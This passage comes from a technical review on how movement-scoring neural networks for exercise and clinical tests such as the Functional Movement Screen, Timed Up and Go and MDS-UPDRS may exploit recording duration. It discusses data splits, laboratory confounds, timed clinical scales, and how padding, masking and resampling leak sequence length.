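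Cavallo and colleagues also showed that the split used to choose a model's settings affects its accuracy on unseen children. Settings chosen with a record-wise split gave an accuracy of 0.58, which was not significantly above chance, while settings chosen with a subject-wise split gave the accuracy of 0.75. Some of the drop in Spilz and Munz's results could have the same cause, since they also tuned their network on a mixture of people before testing it on people it had not seen.

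### The dispute over record-wise splits

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) made the case against record-wise splits prominent. In its example, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a subject-wise test gives about 50% accuracy. If each person contributes ten recordings and a record-wise split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, accuracy rises to 100%, because nobody with Parkinson's walks at 0.4 metres per second.

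The example also shows a second way duration can become a shortcut in movement scoring. Under a record-wise split, a network can use a person's habitual pace to help identify them, then predict their score from their other repetitions in the training data. This can work even if slow people score no lower than fast people on average.

Saeb and colleagues simulated studies with 4 to 32 people and compared the error estimated from subject-wise and record-wise splits with the true error on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was far too low, although the gap narrowed as the number of people grew. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. The 28 papers with record-wise splits had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% for those with subject-wise splits. The papers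 studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

In their activity-recognition experiment, 30 people each performed the same six activities, so a person's identity could not reveal the activity. Yet the record-wise error was about 2% even with only two people, while the subject-wise error started at 27% and fell to about 7% with all 30. Presumably, samples of one person's walking resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. The gap between the two splits therefore measures the whole benefit of having seen a person before, and a shortcut from identity to label is only one possible source of that benefit.

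Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, who had reviewed the paper, responded in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a joint article with a reply by Saeb and colleagues. Little agreed that models can confuse identity with diagnosis but disputed the remedy. He proposed treating each recording as an independent draw from a mixture of people, each with their own typical values. Under this assumption, a random split gives independent training and test data with the same distribution, as standard theory requires. A subject-wise split breaks the second condition, because the test person's values differ from everyone else's. In one set of Parkinson's voice data, he found that this mismatch affected every person and that successive recordings by the same person were almost uncorrelated.

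Little also suggested that the gap may arise because leaving out a person removes a pattern the model needs. The subject-wise result can then be low because the model underfits, meaning it has failed to learn the real relationship. He added that a subject-wise split does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, for example, a model can use signs of age and still score well on the test, as it could with duration.

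The disagreement is about where future recordings will come from. Little's mixture describes more recordings from the same group of people, and a record-wise test correctly estimates performance on those. The mixture does not describe a clinic that sees new patients. Varoquaux formalized the distinction. He wrote that the expected error should average over people when the model will be used on new people, and should be conditional on the person when it will be used to follow someone already in its training data. In the second case, he recommended testing on later recordings of the same person, which a random split does not do. Saeb and colleagues replied that, with a record-wise split and a small enough group, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

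The permutation test helps with the underfitting argument because shuffling the diagnoses leaves no disease pattern for a model to miss. A record-wise AUC of 0.95 after shuffling must therefore come from recognising people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting in their subject-wise results, but concluded that it could not explain the gap by itself. They recommended adding more people, which Cavallo and colleagues' results support. In that study, subject-wise accuracy was at chance with 4 or 10 children in the training set, but rose to 0.61 with 20 and 0.75 with 39. Record-wise accuracy was perfect with only 4.

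There are therefore strong reasons to use subject-wise testing for a system that must score people it wasn't trained on, though Little is right that a new split only reveals this confound and leaves others in place. Studies still differ in how they split their data. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, found that 8.79% of studies left out one subject at a time, while 30.9% used k-fold cross-validation, which can be either record-wise or subject-wise.

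### Problems with leaving out one person

A test on one person gives a very noisy estimate. Varoquaux advised against leaving out single cases and recommended repeated test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. Jeworutzki, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Small Data, Big Challenges*, reached a similar conclusion with squats. Their 46 participants did three one-minute sets and rated their exertion every ten seconds. The classifiers assigned each squat to one of three levels of fatigue. Classifying fatigue is a different task from scoring form, but the movement and sensors are similar.

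Averaged over all classifiers, accuracy was 68% when the same people appeared in both the training and test data, 33% when one person was left out of training, and 39% when several were. With three roughly balanced classes, guessing would give about 33%. For one classifier using IMU data, accuracy ranged from 7% to 64% depending on which person was left out, and from 32% to 47% when several were left out.

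Jeworutzki and colleagues recommend leaving out several people at a time rather than one. Results for single people vary so widely that any one of them is nearly meaningless, although the average over all 46 can still be sound. They cite a study that reported only its best single-person result. One person's data may also lack some of the classes. For example, data from someone who never reports high exertion cannot show whether a classifier recognises it.

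Identity is unlikely to explain all of the 68%, because the same person could pass through several levels of fatigue. Participants did a squat roughly every two seconds, and the researchers filled in the exertion ratings between the ten-second marks. Neighbouring squats were therefore similar and usually had the same label, and a random split could place one in training and the next in the test. Wang and colleagues measured a related effect in functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) recordings, which use light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Their samples overlapped by 80%. A transformer's F1 score was 83.73% with a random split, 59.01% when the test samples came later in time than the training samples, and 55.00% on new people. Most of the inflation came from the overlap. On an EEG dataset without overlapping samples, the drop from the random split to the chronological one was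 only about three points.

Testing a model on one left-out person at a time can also make it look worse than it is. Suppose a study has 20 people with a condition and 20 without, and the model has learned only which group is larger in training. Leaving out a person with the condition leaves 19 with it and 20 without, so the model wrongly predicts that the person doesn't have it. The opposite error occurs when the person left out doesn't have the condition. The model is therefore wrong every time, while random guessing would be right about half the time.

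Something similar may have affected Spilz and Munz's push-up results. About 44% of the push-ups in their dataset had a score of 3, so a rule that always predicted 3 would have been right that often. The network's F1 score of 0.154 on unseen people looks worse, although the two figures are not directly comparable. When most people have a single score and only a few can do the exercise, removing one person from the training data noticeably reduces the share of the score the network must predict for that person. Part of the drop from 0.954 to 0.154 could therefore come from the test design.

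### Traces of the laboratory

A subject-wise split cannot remove cues that many people share, such as traces of the laboratory that made the recordings.

*Deep Learning Unravels Differences Between Kinematic and Kinetic Gait Cycle Time Series* (2024) examined how strong such traces can be, using recordings of 96 healthy children walking in a Dublin laboratory and 31 in a Madrid one. Both laboratories used the same motion-capture system and similar protocols. Each series covered one gait cycle, from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, and had 100 time points, so its length could not reveal which laboratory it came from.

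The researchers trained a deep convolutional network to identify the laboratory from one measurement at a time, such as the angle of the ankle in one plane. They used equal numbers of series from each laboratory, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy was very high for most measurements, and 100% for some, but lower for the joint angles of the pelvis and hip. Testing the network on children excluded from training changed the results only slightly, so it could not have relied mainly on recognising individual children.

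The researchers deleted the first 30 time points, where the Madrid recordings fluctuated more, smoothed the rest, and rescaled each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These corrections barely reduced the network's accuracy in identifying the laboratory, which remained high. The researchers then tried a stronger standardisation, replacing each of the remaining 70 values with its rank divided by 70. Every series now contained the same values, from 1/70 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and only their order differed. Accuracy fell considerably, especially for joint angles, but stayed above 0.7 or 0.8 for many measurements.

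In movement scoring, using this correction to hide which laboratory made a recording can also hide the movement fault. Raters judge a squat partly by its depth, but after ranking, the knee-angle curves of a shallow squat and a deep squat would have exactly the same range. Even ordinary rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 removes much of the difference in range.

Ranking left only the order and rhythm of the values. The network did better on measurements for which the two laboratories differed more in frequency content and in autocorrelation, the relationship between a value and later values in the same series. The room may be one cause of these differences. The Dublin walkway was 14 metres long, while the Madrid one was 8 metres long with less space at the end, and the Madrid children walked more slowly. Slower walking lengthens the part of the cycle in which both feet are on the ground,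 which changes the shape of the curves even when every cycle has 100 time points. The floor, sensor noise and the selection of valid cycles may also have contributed.

The study argues that a model trained on one of two easily distinguishable datasets will be unreliable on the other, but it does not establish this because none of its networks had to diagnose or score anything. The experiments show that the cue is available, as did the network that identified hospitals from chest X-rays. The cue would help a scoring network only if scores differed between laboratories. Researchers can check for such a difference before training, and can sometimes correct it by collecting the full range of scores at each laboratory.

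### Where recordings end and when measurements happen

The way people start and stop recordings can also leave cues. The best-known examples come from anomaly detection, in which a program must find unusual stretches in a time series, such as the readings of a failing machine. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, identified four common flaws in the standard test datasets: problems that are too easy, unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels and what they call run-to-failure bias. Run-to-failure bias arises because many recordings continue until something breaks. The anomaly is then near the end, so a program that marks the last point will often be right without examining the signal.

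Wu and Keogh also solved 316 of the 367 series in a widely used Yahoo benchmark, each with a single line of code that typically flagged any point where the signal jumped by more than a threshold. This 86.1% success rate shows that a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence for a complicated method. It doesn't estimate how the code would do on new data, because they searched for working settings separately for each series. They compare the benchmark to a test in which all the pictures of one mosquito species are JPEG files and all those of another are GIFs.

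Late anomalies are not always an artefact. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that systems usually work normally before they fail, so the pattern may be intrinsic to the task. But a program that monitors a running machine does not know which reading will be the last, so it cannot use a rule based on the end of the file. Newer benchmarks are designed to reduce the problem. For example, TSB-AD, which is used in *PaAno* (2026), corrects inconsistent labels and makes more realistic assumptions about where anomalies occur.

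Spilz and Munz separated the repetitions by hand, and they warn that some recordings may include idle time before or after the movement. If a network learned to use this idle time, its performance could deteriorate once software cut the repetitions more precisely. Idle time also lengthens the recording, so recordings of two squats performed at the same speed can differ in length because of how someone cut them. Jeworutzki and colleagues discarded the first and last squat of each set because these often contain extra movements.

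Cutting would create a shortcut only if it varied with the score. For example, the person marking the repetitions might wait longer for an unsteady participant to come to rest. A subject-wise split would not remove this shortcut, because the same habit would apply to new participants. The shortcut would disappear or change if a different person or program did the cutting.

*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites a 2018 study by Agniel and colleagues as showing that the time of day at which clinicians order a test predicts mortality, in some cases better than the test's result does. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a test at another hour often means that a clinician was worried.

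The amount of data carries similar information. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' standard classification, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class. A model could therefore estimate how ill someone is by counting entries, much as a scoring network could count time steps.

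These cues reflect clinical judgement, so they can remain useful for new patients in the same hospital. Whether they are shortcuts depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict who will die may reasonably use a clinician's decision to order a test at three in the morning, but a model meant to find what the clinician has missed should not. Both would become less reliable if the hospital changed its testing routine. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) acknowledges that sicker patients are tested more often, and it measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

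Movement studies can have the same dependence between ability and the amount of data. In Spilz and Munz's study, participants stopped when they could no longer continue without risking injury, so weaker participants could contribute fewer repetitions. A network can use this count if it receives a whole set at once, as with the KIMORE recordings, which each contain several repetitions, but not if it scores one repetition at a time. If patients who struggle stop early, the shortest recordings in such a dataset could belong to the people with the poorest form, even though their repetitions were slow.

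## The view that duration belongs in the score

A network that relies on duration isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Physiotherapists, neurologists and surgeons often time movements because slowness can be a direct effect of a stroke, Parkinson's disease or lack of skill. On many of their tests, a network that ignored duration would give wrong scores.

### Tests in which time is the result

The simplest case is the Timed Up and Go, a mobility test for older people. According to the CDC's *Timed Up & Go (TUG)* (2017), a form from the US public health agency, the patient sits in an armchair and, on the word "Go", stands up, walks three metres at their normal pace, turns, walks back and sits down. The clinician times the patient from "Go" until they have sat down. An older adult who takes 12 seconds or more is at risk of falling. If a sensor recorded for exactly that time, a network could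 apply this threshold using sequence length alone.

The Wolf Motor Function Test measures how well people can use an arm after a stroke. In *Assessing Wolf Motor Function Test as Outcome Measure for Research*, Wolf, Catlin and colleagues (2001) timed 19 people who had had a stroke and 19 unimpaired people, matched by sex and approximate age, on 15 tasks, from placing a forearm on a table to folding a towel. Participants did each task as quickly as possible, with a limit of 120 seconds. In the first session, one rater's average time was 9.39 seconds for the more affected arm after stroke and 1.63 seconds for the dominant arm of the unimpaired group.

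The same people took the arm section of the Fugl-Meyer assessment, in which a rater gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 33 items, mostly movements and reflexes. The timed test distinguished even the less affected arm of the stroke group from the arms of the unimpaired group. The Fugl-Meyer scores did not, because nearly everyone was close to the maximum of 66. Raters also agreed almost perfectly on the times (reliability 0.97 to 0.99) but poorly on about a quarter of the Fugl-Meyer items. Removing duration from a scoring network could therefore discard the most sensitive and repeatable information in the recording.

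In the Box and Block Test, speed determines the score even though every recording has the same length. According to *Box and Blocks Test Instructions* (2017) from Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, the patient has one minute to carry blocks over a partition, one at a time and as quickly as possible, and the score is the number of blocks moved. Someone who moves 30 blocks averages two seconds per block, but a network could not learn this from the sequence length and would have to count the blocks or measure the pace of the hand.

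### Scales that combine time with other criteria

The Action Research Arm Test has 19 tasks, most of which involve grasping and moving objects, and each gets a score from 0 to 3. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Action Research Arm Test*, the score depends on both movement quality and a time limit. In a standardised version, patients score 3 if they perform the task normally within five seconds, and 2 if they complete it with great difficulty or take between 5 and 60 seconds. They score 1 if they complete only part of the task within 60 seconds, and 0 if they can't complete any part of it in that time.

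A fast time is necessary for full marks but isn't enough. *Quantifying an Upper Extremity Everyday Task With 3D Kinematic Analysis* states that the maximum total of 57 requires completing every task within five seconds with a correct movement and grasp. A patient who lifts a block in four seconds with an abnormal grasp should get a 2, but a network that used only time would give a 3. The time limit can vary between studies. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Remote Categorization of Upper Limb Outcome After Stroke*, raters used published limits from older adults without stroke to decide whether a patient had taken abnormally long.

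The MDS-UPDRS, the standard scale neurologists use to rate Parkinson's disease, sets no time limit in seconds for most movements (International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society, 2008). In one item, the patient taps the index finger on the thumb ten times, as quickly and as widely as possible. The examiner considers speed, size, hesitations, halts and whether the taps get smaller, then gives a score from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). Slowing alone is enough to raise the score, to 1 if it is slight, 2 if mild and 3 if moderate. The same applies to opening the hand, rotating the forearm, tapping the toes and stamping the foot.

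Another item on the same scale tests for tremor during movement. The patient moves a finger back and forth between their nose and the examiner's finger, slowly enough not to hide any tremor, and the examiner rates only the tremor's largest amplitude. A network that scores the whole examination should therefore use speed for finger tapping but ignore it for this tremor item.

Completion time is also an accepted measure of surgical skill, although some networks can rate surgeons from short windows of a recording that do not reveal it. If each of the six items in the JIGSAWS surgical ratings is scored from 1 to 5, the "time and motion" item can change the total by at most 4 points. Time may still predict scores on the other items, because skilled surgeons may be both faster and more precise.

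### The deep squat has no time criterion

The Functional Movement Screen was designed for a different purpose. Cook, Burton and Hoogenboom (2006), in *Pre-Participation Screening*, objected that ordinary fitness tests measure how much people can do without considering how they do it. A deep squat earns a 3 if it meets four criteria at the bottom:

- the upper torso is parallel with the shin or closer to vertical
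- the thigh is below horizontal
- the knees are aligned over the feet
- the dowel, a rod held overhead, is also aligned over the feet

Someone who meets these criteria only with a board under the heels gets a 2, and someone who fails even with the board gets a 1. None of the criteria mentions time. The criteria table in *Association between functional movement quality, core stability, and athletic performance* (2026) doesn't include time for the squat either.

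The screen does include a criterion about relative timing. In the push-up, the body must lift as a unit, without the spine lagging behind, according to *FMS Scoring Criteria* (2023) from Curl BC, British Columbia's curling association. A slow push-up can meet this criterion even when a fast one fails it, so a network may need information about when each part of the body moves but not about how long the repetition lasts.

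Spilz, Oppel and Munz (2025), in *Boosting Automatic Exercise Evaluation Through Musculoskeletal Simulation-Based IMU Data Augmentation*, turned the squat criteria into a decision tree that didn't use time. They reconstructed body positions from sensor data for about 600 squats by 15 people and tried 10 million combinations of thresholds. The best combination reproduced the physiotherapists' scores with an F1 of 0.839 (geometric mean over the three classes). This is probably optimistic because they chose the thresholds using the same squats, but it suggests that body position can account for most of the scores. The remaining errors could come from vague criteria or disagreement between raters, and the result doesn't rule out some influence of pace.

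Raters may also depart from the written criteria. *Altered sagittal plane mechanics is associated with Functional Movement Screen deep squat* reports measured thigh angles for people who scored 1, 2 and 3. On average, the thigh passed horizontal in all three groups, although the angle in the lowest-scoring group differed significantly from the others. Some people may have lost marks on other criteria, or the raters may have judged depth differently from the rubric. A rubric without a time criterion is therefore good evidence that duration should not affect the score, but duration may still have affected the raters.

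### Why duration and score go together

On the timed scales, duration affects the score by rule, so the relationship should hold at a new clinic that uses the same scale and starts and stops the clock at the same points. It should also hold if the instruction changes from "at your normal pace" to "as fast as possible", because the rule converts whatever time the patient takes into a score. But the score may no longer mean the same thing. Suppose someone completes the Timed Up and Go in 13 seconds at their normal pace and in 10 when hurrying. The new instruction would put them below the 12-second threshold without making them any less likely to fall.

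Impairment can also cause both slowness and a low score when raters ignore time. In the stroke group, Wolf and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.54 to −0.68 between the time for the more affected arm and its Fugl-Meyer score. Only one of the 33 Fugl-Meyer items concerns speed, and it is worth at most 2 of the 66 points, so the scoring rule can't explain much of the correlation. Impairment probably explains most of it. But going by the squared correlations, time accounts for only 29% to 46% of the variation in the ranks, and estimates from 19 people are imprecise.

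Such a correlation should hold at a new clinic with similar patients. It would be weaker where everyone has a mild impairment, since scores would vary less, and it would mislead for patients who are slow because they are cautious or tired. The effect of telling patients to move "as fast as possible" is harder to predict. It could strengthen the correlation by removing differences in preferred pace, or reverse it if people who hurry make more mistakes. Wolf and colleagues gave everyone this instruction, so their results do not show how closely duration would follow the score in squats at a comfortable pace.

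Sometimes the recording procedure alone links duration to the score. Cook and colleagues allow up to three attempts at the deep squat, and anyone who doesn't earn a 3 repeats the test with the board. If the camera runs throughout, lower scores will lead to longer recordings even if every squat lasts two seconds. The correlation would disappear at a clinic that saved each squat separately. It could remain even if people were told to move "as fast as possible", because the extra attempts would still take time.

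The wording of the instructions could also create a correlation between duration and score. Cook and colleagues have people "descend slowly" and do not mention a pause at the bottom. The script published by Curl BC omits "slowly" but has people hold the lowest position "for a count of one". Suppose one clinic uses the first wording with mostly athletes, and another uses the second with mostly patients. Duration could then predict the score in the combined data just because the two groups heard different instructions. The correlation would probably not hold at a new clinic, or if everyone heard the same instructions.

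### Would the rater change the score?

We can often decide whether duration belongs in a score by asking whether the rater would change the score if only the duration changed. A squat replayed at half speed passes through the same positions in the same order, so under the written criteria it should get the same score. Ten finger taps replayed at half speed should get a worse score.

| Measure | Would the score change if only the duration changed? |
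|---|---|
| Timed Up and Go | Yes, because the time is the score |
| Wolf test times | Yes, up to the 120-second limit |
| Box and Block Test | Yes, because slower transfers mean fewer blocks in the minute |
| Action Research Arm Test | Only if the time crossed a limit, such as five seconds |
| Finger tapping in Parkinson's disease | Yes, if the examiner noticed the slowing |
| Tremor during movement in Parkinson's disease | No, unless the movement became fast enough to hide the tremor |
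| JIGSAWS total | Possibly, through the "time and motion" item |
| Deep squat | No, under the written criteria |

It also matters where the extra time falls. A two-second halt between finger taps should affect the score, but two seconds of stillness before the first tap should not, even though both make the recording longer. So even on a timed scale, a network that uses total recording length can be wrong, because the relevant duration is the time from when the rater starts judging to when the rater stops.

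Raters may take duration into account even when the written rubric does not. A physiotherapist might see a slow squat as laboured and give it a 2 even though it meets every criterion for a 3. If raters do this consistently, a network meant to predict their scores should use duration, but a network meant to apply the rubric should not. Researchers could test whether duration affects raters' scores by showing them the same skeleton animation at two speeds.

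When impairment causes both slowness and a low score, duration may not belong in the score even though it predicts the score well. Duration might still help find patients who need a full assessment. It is a poor basis for feedback on an exercise, because patients could improve their scores by hurrying without moving any better.

### What a stopwatch misses

A network that measures only time is little more useful than a stopwatch. On the Timed Up and Go, it might save a clinician some work by finding the start and end automatically. A network could contribute more by detecting the signs that the CDC has clinicians record along with the time, such as short strides, shuffling or steadying oneself on a wall. These signs can indicate a neurological problem but do not change the 12-second threshold.

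For scales that combine time and quality, comparing a network with time alone would show how much the network adds. Ahmed and Rikakis (2025), in *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis*, trained video networks to separate scores of 2 from scores of 3 on the Action Research Arm Test. They used 500 video segments from 50 patients, half with each score, and reached 89.0% accuracy on the validation set. The five-second limit helps define the boundary between these scores, but they did not report how well a time threshold alone would do. They also split the data randomly by record rather than by patient.

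Another objection is that time-based scores miss how people move. Cook and colleagues compare two people who both do an above-average number of sit-ups and would be rated equally by count, although one moves efficiently and the other pulls with the neck and upper body. *Enhancing Box and Block Test with Computer Vision* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument with measurements from stroke patients.

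They recorded 136 Box and Block Tests by 48 healthy people and 7 people who had had a stroke, then estimated the angles of the fingers, arm and trunk in each video frame. For each patient, they measured how far these postures were from the most similar healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is typical of healthy people. They left out changes over time because the block count already measures speed. These are the results for two pairs of patients with similar counts:

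| Patient | Blocks, more impaired side | Posture deviation | Blocks, less impaired side | Posture deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.06 | 39.7 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1.93 | 38.7 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 2.01 | 30.0 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 1.52 | 30.3 | 1.53 |

Patients 2 and 7 moved about the same number of blocks, but patient 2's postures were further from healthy ones on both sides. Patients 1 and 6 had similar deviations on the more impaired side, but Robinson and colleagues report that the two patients' postures formed different clusters. They suggest that such patients may need different treatment despite having the same score.

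This is good evidence that similar counts can occur with different postures, but weaker evidence about which patient moved better, because no rater scored the quality of these movements and an unusual posture isn't necessarily a worse one. Patient 6 had the lowest Fugl-Meyer score of the seven (29) and patient 2 the highest (58), yet patient 2's more impaired side deviated slightly more than patient 6's.

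Clinicians can already keep both kinds of information by recording them separately. *Robot-Assisted Bimanual Training Improves Hand Function in Patients With Subacute Stroke* describes a version of the Wolf test with a movement-quality scale from 0 to 5 alongside the times. Ahmed and Rikakis similarly display the time beside the predicted score. In *Reducing Robotic Upper-Limb Assessment Time While Maintaining Precision*, Akbarifar, Maghsoodi and colleagues (2025) treat movement time and reaction time as separate measures of reaching after a stroke. This matters because resampling every reach to 64 points removes its original length. With separate results, a clinician can tell whether a patient has become faster, moves better, or both.

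## Whether networks use length, and how it reaches them

A network can use duration only if its input contains information about it. Most preprocessing gives every recording the same number of rows, but that information often survives in another form.

Tan, Petitjean and colleagues (2019), in *Time series classification for varying length series*, distinguish two reasons why recordings of the same process differ in length. The process may run at a different speed relative to the sampling rate, or the recording may start or stop at a different point. They illustrate this with strings of letters: one should stretch "bat" to match "bbaatt", but cut "batman" to match "bat". In their example of six series from three classes, rescaling grouped the series correctly when sampling rates differed, and padding did so when end points differed. The wrong treatment separated two series of the same class.

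Resampling recordings to the same length can make equally fast squats appear to have different speeds. Suppose two people each squat for two seconds, but one recording also includes a second of standing still. At 120 samples a second, the recordings have 240 and 360 time steps. If we resample both to 256 time steps, the squat fills all 256 in one recording but only about 171 in the other.

### Padding and averaging

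Averaging over all rows, including zero padding, reveals length, as in the earlier example of a channel that is 1 on real rows and 0 on padding. A masked average counts only the real rows, so that channel averages 1 for both a 240-step and a 480-step repetition.

Masking removes duration from this average only because the channel is constant. If the channel measures speed, its masked average is the distance covered divided by the time taken. A thigh that rotates 90° down and 90° back up averages 90° per second in a two-second squat and 45° per second in a four-second one. If everyone squats to a similar depth, this average gives a close estimate of how long the squat took.

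Convolutions can also expose a recording's length, because they can detect where the padding begins. A convolution slides a small filter along the recording, and a filter that subtracts each value from the one before it responds strongly when the signal drops to zero. This drop is large in raw accelerometer data because even a motionless sensor measures about 9.8 m/s² from gravity, so padding looks different from a person standing still. If the network's later layers have a separate weight for each time position, they can distinguish an edge at step 240 from one at step 480. Taking the maximum over time discards the edge's position, but a masked average still depends on it. If a filter outputs 1 at the edge and 0 elsewhere, its masked average is about 1/240 or 1/480.

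*Convolutional Neural Networks for Time-dependent Classification of Variable-length Time Series* (Sawada, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2022) describes global pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number, as the usual way for convolutional networks to cancel differences in length. Pooling makes the outputs the same size, but they can still depend on duration, as the thigh example shows.

The network in *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) takes whole JIGSAWS recordings of any length. Each recording has 76 motion variables, including linear and rotational velocities, sampled 30 times a second. After three layers of convolutions, the network averages each channel over time. It assigned surgeons to three levels of experience with 100% accuracy for suturing and needle passing and 92.1% for knot tying.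 An earlier network that classified fixed-length windows had reached 93.4%, 89.9% and 84.9% on these tasks, respectively.

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues credit part of this improvement to no longer having to make the recordings equal in length. Access to the total duration could also have helped, since less experienced surgeons may take longer. The two networks differed in other ways too, and no experiment separated these explanations. The same surgeons appeared in the training and test data. A second version of the network predicted the six JIGSAWS ratings, but the results give only the average correlation, so they don't show whether the network did best on "time and motion".

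Exposing length through padding doesn't always improve accuracy. *A Hierarchical Learning Approach for Human Action Recognition* describes earlier work by Imran and Raman, who trained a conventional convolutional network to recognise actions from IMU signals. They used random excerpts of 107 steps, the length of the shortest action. When they replaced these with whole recordings padded to 326 steps, the length of the longest, accuracy fell by nearly 7%, even though the padded input included more of each movement and indicated its duration. Duration may have been a poor guide to the answer in this action recognition task.

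Some researchers avoid both padding and resampling by taking a segment of the same length from every recording. *Proof-of-Concept of IMU-Based Detection of ICU-Relevant Agitation Motion Patterns in Healthy Volunteers* uses eight seconds from each trial, divided into one-second windows of 25 time points. That works for agitation, which continues throughout the trial, but a squat score applies to the whole repetition.

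### Counting the steps that remain

Masking can also leave duration available to a recurrent network, which can still count the real time steps. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are well suited to this because they are recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps. *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne, 2022) cites earlier research showing that LSTMs can count the steps in a sequence.

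Transformers have no running state, but they usually receive a code for each row's position, because otherwise they could not use the order of the rows. If the code were the row number, its average over n real rows would be (n + 1)/2, or 120.5 for a 240-step repetition and 240.5 for a 480-step one. The position codes used in practice are more complicated, but they can carry the same information about length.

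The network that Spilz and Munz built for the FMS combines several of these routes. They considered resampling and rejected it because it would discard the relationship between acceleration and time, which determines how fast the body is moving. Instead, they

1. padded all repetitions with zeros to the same length,
2. divided each one into equal windows that did not overlap,
3. applied the same convolutional layers to every window, and
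4. passed the results, one window at a time, through a masking layer to an LSTM.

The masking layer was meant to make the LSTM skip windows that contained only zeros. With ten windows of 60 time steps each, a 240-step squat fills four windows and a 480-step squat fills eight, so the LSTM processes twice as many windows for the longer squat. In a 250-step squat, the fifth window contains ten time steps of movement followed by 50 of zeros, and the convolutions can detect where the movement ends.

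The mask may not have worked as intended, because it comes after the convolutions. Convolutional layers normally add a learned constant, called a bias, to their output. An empty window can therefore produce nonzero values, and a mask that skips only zeros would not skip it. The LSTM would then receive four windows of movement followed by six identical empty ones, which would also reveal the length.

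Spilz and Munz warned that repetitions cut by hand can include idle time before or after the movement, which would add to the number of filled windows. They recommended cutting the repetitions automatically and measuring how this affected the network's performance. Without that comparison, a network that responded to length could be responding to the pace of the squat, the habits of the person who cut the recording, or both.

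### Resampled sensor data

Resampling removes the number of rows as a cue, but raw IMU data still contain duration because the sensors measure rates of change. Let θ(t) be the angle of the thigh during a squat. If someone follows exactly the same path in twice the time, the angle becomes θ(t/2), and by the chain rule

angular velocity = ½ θ′(t/2)

angular acceleration = ¼ θ″(t/2)

The same factors apply to the velocity and acceleration of any point on the body. More generally, taking k times as long divides velocities by k and accelerations by k².

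Resampling both squats to 256 rows lines up the corresponding moments but doesn't change the measured values. If the thigh's peak angular velocity is 120° per second in the fast squat, it is 60° per second in the slow one. A peak acceleration from motion of 4 m/s² in the fast squat corresponds to 1 m/s² in the slow one. The accelerometer's total reading doesn't shrink by a factor of four, because it also includes gravity, which depends on the sensor's orientation and not on speed. The gyroscope, which measures angular velocity, shows the difference in speed more clearly.

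This signal also depends on depth. A squat in which the thigh rotates 54° each way in two seconds has the same average angular speed, about 54° per second, as one in which it rotates 90° each way in 3.3 seconds. A network that gave low scores for low angular speed would penalise both a shallow squat and a slow, deep one. Once resampling has removed the time scale, the network would need other information, such as the direction of gravity, to tell the two apart. Spilz and Munz had good reason to keep the time scale, although this also kept the possible shortcut.

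Orientations avoid most of this problem. They describe where each body segment points, not how fast it turns, so if one squat is a uniformly slowed version of another, the two give identical sequences after resampling. In 2025, the same group (Spilz and colleagues) converted the sensor data to quaternions, which describe an orientation with four numbers, and interpolated every repetition to 256 time steps. *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (Spilz, Oppel and Munz, 2026) used the same input for two FMS exercises and two exercises for foot drop.

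Some timing information can remain after resampling. Idle time still compresses the movement into fewer rows, and a long pause at the bottom of a squat takes up more rows than a short one. Interpolation may also smooth sensor noise differently in short and long recordings. These cues are probably much harder for a network to use than the number of time steps.

### Random sequences and product reviews

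A network could use duration through these routes, but their existence does not prove that it does. The clearest evidence that networks use length comes from text, where researchers have deliberately made length predict the answer.

Baillargeon and colleagues first used sequences whose two classes differed only in their distributions of length. Each element was a list of 300 random numbers. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 sequences and tested it on another 10,000. An LSTM that did not use length should be right half the time. The last column below gives the accuracy of the best possible rule based on length alone, calculated from the length distributions they used.

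| Mean length (standard deviation), class 0 | Mean length (standard deviation), class 1 | Overlap | LSTM accuracy | Best possible from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2) | 10 (2) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 (2) | 11 (2) | 80% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 10 (2) | 13 (3) | 50% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 10 (2) | 20 (4) | 10% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 10 (2) | 100 (10) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The LSTM used nearly all the information that length could provide when the overlap was 50% or less, but almost none when it was 80%, even though a simple length threshold could still have been right 60% of the time. It may have fitted random details of the training sequences instead. A small difference in average duration between good and poor squats therefore doesn't necessarily become a shortcut.

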